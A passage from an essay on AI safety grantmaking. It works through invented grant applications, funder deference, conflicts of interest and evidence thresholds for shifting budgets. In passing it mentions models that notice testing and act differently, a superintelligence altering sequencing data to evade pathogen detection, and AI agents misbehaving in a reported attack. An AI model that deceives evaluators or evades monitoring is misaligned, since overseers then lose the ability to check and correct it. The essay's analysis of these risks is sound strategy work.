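Coefficient Giving makes far larger grants to organizations. The $160 million it approved for Resolution would cover 3,200 grants of $50,000. It also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress and is roughly tripling its capacity. Its technical programme is broad. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* covers model transparency, theory and misbehavior in language models. Its two motivations are making AI agents of near-human ability safe and finding methods that could scale to superintelligence. One team plans for transformative AI within a few years, while the others spread their planning across later dates.

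The choice between the two approaches depends on whether trustworthy near-human systems would help people align the stronger systems that come next. If they would, work on today's models is also work on superintelligence, and Coefficient Giving's breadth makes sense. If they wouldn't, most of that work will stop being useful when the stronger systems arrive. Christiano thinks nobody can yet count on any of the current fixes, and his own organization works on theory as a backup plan. A funder who is unsure can reasonably support both approaches, but $50,000 is too little to divide between them.

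### Why the author declines evaluations and interpretability

Evaluations test what AI systems can do and how they behave. The LessWrong post objects that evaluations can warn people about a misaligned superintelligence but can't fix it, that a model may notice it is being tested and behave differently, and that the field already has too much money.

A warning can still lead to delay, which the author wants. In November 2026 METR published a report on how much AI is accelerating AI research, and Zvi writes in *AI #194* that many people greatly changed their timelines in response. Politicians are unlikely to slow an industry without evidence of that kind. The author's point about money is more convincing. Epoch AI alone will receive almost $23 million a year, so another $50,000 for measuring AI progress would change very little.

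The author worries that interpretability will make models more powerful before it helps anyone align them, but allows rare exceptions for researchers who might produce a critical insight. Which effect comes first probably differs between projects. For example, a method for detecting hidden goals has an obvious safety use, while a method for finding which parts of a network do no useful work would mostly make models cheaper. A funder could ask each applicant what a developer could do with the result as soon as it was published.

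### A test for applications

A funder with a narrow mandate can ask every applicant to fill in the blanks in one sentence: "If superintelligence arrives, things go better because [someone] does [something they otherwise wouldn't have done]." "We will raise awareness" is too vague because it doesn't say who would act differently or what they would do. "A senator's staff will use our draft to write a limit on the largest training runs" is specific enough, even if it is unlikely. The funder can then ask how likely each step is and whether it would happen without the grant.

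A funder can't choose grants by expected-value thresholds alone, because they are too easy to pass. The worried funder's $160 million theory grant needed only about a 0.3% chance of success to beat pandemic defences. At the same ratio of cost to probability, a $45,000 theory grant needs a chance of about one in 1.2 million. Nobody can show that an applicant's chance is lower than that, so a funder who relied on the threshold would have to approve almost everyone.

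The three applications below are invented.

A mathematician asks for $45,000 for a nine-month theory project to prove under what conditions an AI system that rewrites itself will keep accepting correction. She says a company building such a system will then choose a design that meets those conditions, so people can still switch it off.

The most doubtful step is whether the conditions could hold for a trained neural network rather than just an idealized agent. The funder should ask her to describe a trained system that might satisfy them. If she can't, the mathematics may be excellent, but it is better suited to a mathematics funder. If she can, the funder could pay $15,000 for the first three months and the rest once she has worked through a small example, whatever the result.

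A laboratory asks for $50,000 for a pathogen-detection network that would look for unfamiliar genetic sequences in the wastewater of two airports. It argues that when an AI system releases an engineered virus, health officials will find it weeks earlier and people will put on masks in time.

A superintelligence could get around this by altering the sequencing data or switching to a plan that needs no virus, so a funder who shares the views in the LessWrong post should decline. A funder who mostly fears systems slightly more capable than people could accept, because those systems might have only one workable plan.

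A refused project may still find funding elsewhere. The LessWrong author takes applications through grantmaking.ai, which *Open Thread 441* describes as a public repository where donors can share evaluations and coordinate. Its pending grants on Manifund include one for wider use of DNA synthesis screening, which checks orders for dangerous sequences, and $15,000 for putting mathematical safety research into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The biosecurity call in *Open Thread 428*, which closed in May, asked for no more than 500 words at first, so if the laboratory were referred to a similar round, it could write a first application in an afternoon.

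**Security for model weights.** Two engineers ask for $48,000 to design and publish a device that limits how fast data can leave a data center. A thief who can send 100 megabytes a second can copy one terabyte of model weights in less than three hours. Limiting the rate to one megabyte a second would increase that to eleven and a half days, during which somebody might notice the theft.

This project aims to keep a dangerous model away from criminals and to protect a careful company's lead over its rivals. Only the second aim counts under a narrow mandate, so the justification for the grant has to be that a rival fails to steal the model and the leading company uses the time to test its own. In the earlier example, thefts raised the worried funder's estimate of the risk from superintelligence by 1.4 percentage points. If the device has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing that increase, the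 grant reduces the risk by an expected 0.00014 percentage points, about three times as much as the same money would in the earlier example of a campaign for delay.

The benefit disappears if the company uses its lead to train a stronger model instead. The funder should also ask why AI companies don't pay for this themselves. A good answer would be that no company has much reason to write and publish a design that governments could then require every company to use. Protection against criminals is a bonus if the project is worth funding on these grounds, but a cybersecurity funder should pay if that protection is the only justification.

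### Applications rewritten to fit

In the LessWrong post, the grantmaker promises to search applications for "superintelligence risk" and "superintelligence alignment", and expects to read any that contain them. This saves time, but applicants who see the post can add those phrases just to get their applications read.

A funder can delete those phrases from an application and see whether the staff, budget or milestones would have to change. If nothing would, the applicant has probably relabelled an existing project. The funder can also ask for the version sent to other funders. Across a whole round, a jump in applications that mention superintelligence, without any new kinds of work, is a sign of relabelling. Some relabelled projects will still be good, and the funder can apply the one-sentence test to them as to any other application.

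### Projects that other funders turned down

A small funder who looks for neglected projects will find many that larger funders have already rejected. If those funders had good reasons, the small funder ends up funding the weakest projects, a problem called adverse selection. The LessWrong author doesn't consider this important, and reports seeing many of the best cheap opportunities go unfunded.

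A commenter on the post replies that funders can go wrong by deferring to other people's judgment too little or too much. A funder that ignores others' judgment will overrate its grantees, because others may have seen a problem that it missed. When funders defer too much, they count the same evidence twice, and a few people's mistakes misdirect everyone's money.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose half of all applications are good, and a careful funder refuses 90% of the bad ones and 40% of the good ones. Of the projects it refuses, 31% are good. If three such funders refuse a project independently, the chance that it is good falls to 8%. If the second and third just copy the first, the chance stays at 31%. If a funder refuses a project because nobody had time to read the application, the chance stays at 50%.

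Many real refusals are uninformative. Coefficient Giving is short of staff and expects to turn down even good proposals. Zvi, who evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, says he couldn't seriously investigate all the promising ones even after working well beyond the required hours. But Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that when his team looked for what it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent, ready-to-start projects it found. His evidence and the LessWrong author's come from different people looking in different places, and neither is a count. The practical answer is to ask applicants which funders refused them and why, then check after a year or two whether the refused projects did worse than the rest.

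Deference matters most when a project could do harm. Suppose ten funders each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one. If any of them can pay for it alone, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. A funder can take more risks with a proof that might lead nowhere than with a political campaign that might backfire or research that might speed up AI.

### Friends, colleagues and shareholders

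The LessWrong post treats friendship or past collaboration with a grantee as a mild conflict of interest, and rules out grants only for serious conflicts, such as those involving partners or plausible romantic interests. Long acquaintance does reveal a person's skill and character, as the post argues, but friends also tend to share a funder's assumptions, and the funder may never consider a stranger with a better idea.

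A funder can look for favoritism by comparing friends' share of the applicants with their share of the grantees. If friends are 20% of the applicants and 70% of the grantees, the funder should have an outsider score a sample of applications with the names removed. The author's donor prefers applications that anyone can read, which makes this check possible.

Donors have conflicts of interest too. Someone whose wealth is in Anthropic shares could lose a fortune if a campaign for delay succeeded. They might fund it anyway, but a grantmaker who advises such donors should notice if technical research is repeatedly chosen over campaigns for a pause without anyone writing down why.

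### Money that rises and falls with AI companies

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), this projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Anthropic has now listed at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KSL estimates that Anthropic's founders have pledged $112 billion, but many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring.

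A similar estimate also depends directly on share prices. In The Business Times' *US blockbuster IPOs are creating new millionaires*, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe counted about $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, $90 billion from Anthropic's founders and $60 billion from Anthropic's donation-matching programme. Her low estimate is a tenth of that total, or $37 billion a year, and it would fall to $7.4 billion if both companies lost 80% of their value. Before Anthropic listed, a philanthropy adviser quoted in Spear's' *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy* had seen no hard evidence of billions being committed to big problems.

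Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely an 80% fall is within two years. One person he consulted reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the field's main donors, also have much of their wealth tied to AI. If donors like these cut their giving in proportion to an 80% fall, a charity that gets 80% of its income from them would lose 64% of its budget.

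Another of Chen's commenters suggests this may be fine, because money would be worth much less in that world. But it may be worth more, because although a crash would make early superintelligence less likely, it would also remove most of the other funding. Suppose a crash cut the worried funder's estimate of the risk from 50% to 30%, so that the odds fell from 1 to 0.43, and cut AI safety funding to a fifth. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar would do about twice as much good as before (0.43 ÷ 0.2).

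This is a reason to keep some money outside AI shares. A reason to hold them is that they pay best if AI advances quickly, which is when a worried funder may most want to spend. At a minimum, a funder should keep enough in other assets to cover the grants it has already promised. Stan adds that outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. A crash could therefore close the groups that investigate incidents just as companies were looking for costs to cut.

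### When the whole field has one blind spot

New donors don't necessarily change who chooses the grants. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* explains that individuals can now join Coefficient Giving's funds, which seek donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. This suits a rich engineer with little free time, but the same people still choose the grants. Advice can also come from people with ties to Coefficient Giving. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* discloses that Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder and the writer's former employer. The number of funders can also be misleading, because some give through others. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) warns that its tables may count some of this money twice.

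Leicht's *The Flood* gives an example from Washington of the problems this can cause. A draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have created a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI, in exchange for overriding many other state laws. Prominent AI safety groups rejected it, and one ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht liked the draft and admits his bias, but his argument doesn't depend on whether the bill was good. He argues that the few established groups have all bet that waiting will bring a better deal, so a donor who disagrees has almost nobody to fund.

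A funder can look for this problem by listing the serious strategies that no grantee is pursuing, then asking whether anyone rejected them on purpose. If a strategy is missing because nobody applied to work on it, the funder may have to find someone who will.

### Evidence that should change the weights

Most news about AI shouldn't change a funder's budget, because it isn't strong enough to reverse the decision. A funder can work out in advance what news would be strong enough. The table uses the near-certain and hopeful funders from the budget examples and changes one number at a time.

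| Funder and present choice | Number to watch | Now | Switch if it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain, all to superintelligence | Chance that somebody builds superintelligence | 80% | below about 66% |
| Near-certain, all to superintelligence | AI safety money compared with biosecurity money | 6.7 to 1 | above about 13 to 1 |
| Hopeful, all to biosecurity | Chance that superintelligence is unaligned | 30% | above about 68% |
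| Hopeful, all to biosecurity | Share of AI safety money that addresses superintelligence | assumed 100% | below about 39% |

New AI wealth could push funding past the second of these lines within a year or two. If 5% of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would have about $3 billion a year, 20 times what Coefficient Giving has committed to biosecurity so far this year. Even the near-certain funder would then do more good by giving the next dollar to biosecurity, unless biosecurity funding also grew or most of the new money went to something other than superintelligence.

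An enforceable international agreement to stop could lower the first number, and so could the passage of time. Suppose the near-certain funder's 80% includes a 20% chance that superintelligence arrives in 2027 and another 20% for 2028. If 2027 passes without it, the 80% falls to 75%, and if 2028 does too, it falls to 67%, which is almost low enough for the funder to switch. Zvi warns people to be ready for 2029 to look mostly normal, and not to treat a quiet 2027 as proof that the worriers were wrong. On these numbers, he is right about one quiet year, but several should count as substantial evidence against the worriers.

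For the hopeful funder, the most useful evidence is whether AI systems keep misbehaving after companies fix the conditions that seemed to cause it. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* sees little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted of their own volition, and considers people's use of AI a real danger whether or not the software is autonomous. The article claims no special knowledge of AI, and a system doesn't need volition in the article's sense to pursue a harmful goal. But if the trouble came mainly from impossible tasks and weak security, better tests should mostly end it. Similar attacks during ordinary office work would be evidence against that explanation. Moving this funder from 30% to 68% would take much stronger evidence than the July attack alone.

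The grantmaker should also watch the other risks. It should give pandemics more weight if someone makes a serious attempt to create mirror bacteria, or if chatbots clearly help novices in a repeat of the laboratory trial.

Some evidence changes which superintelligence grants to make but not how much to spend on them in total. Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* cites a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favored slowing or stopping AI development, though AI came only 22nd out of 39 in another pollster's ranking of issues by importance to voters. If public support triples a campaign's chance of winning a delay, it triples the campaign's value. Zvi also reports that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks, which weakens the case for buying computing time for automated alignment research, at least with that model.

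A funder also has to avoid counting the same evidence several times. METR's November report apparently helped persuade several well-known forecasters that superintelligence could come very soon. A funder who updates on the report, and again on each forecaster it persuaded, will end up far too confident.

A small funder can check these numbers before each round of grants, or every three months, and redo the full estimates once a year. If a number crosses its line, that should prompt a review at once. 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Rob Wiblin advised staff at AI companies to reassess whether events had overtaken their projects and, if so, to move immediately. Funders can't move that fast without hurting people who left jobs because of a promised grant. They can honor existing grants and send new money elsewhere, which is much easier after a nine-month grant than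 in the first year of a three-year one.
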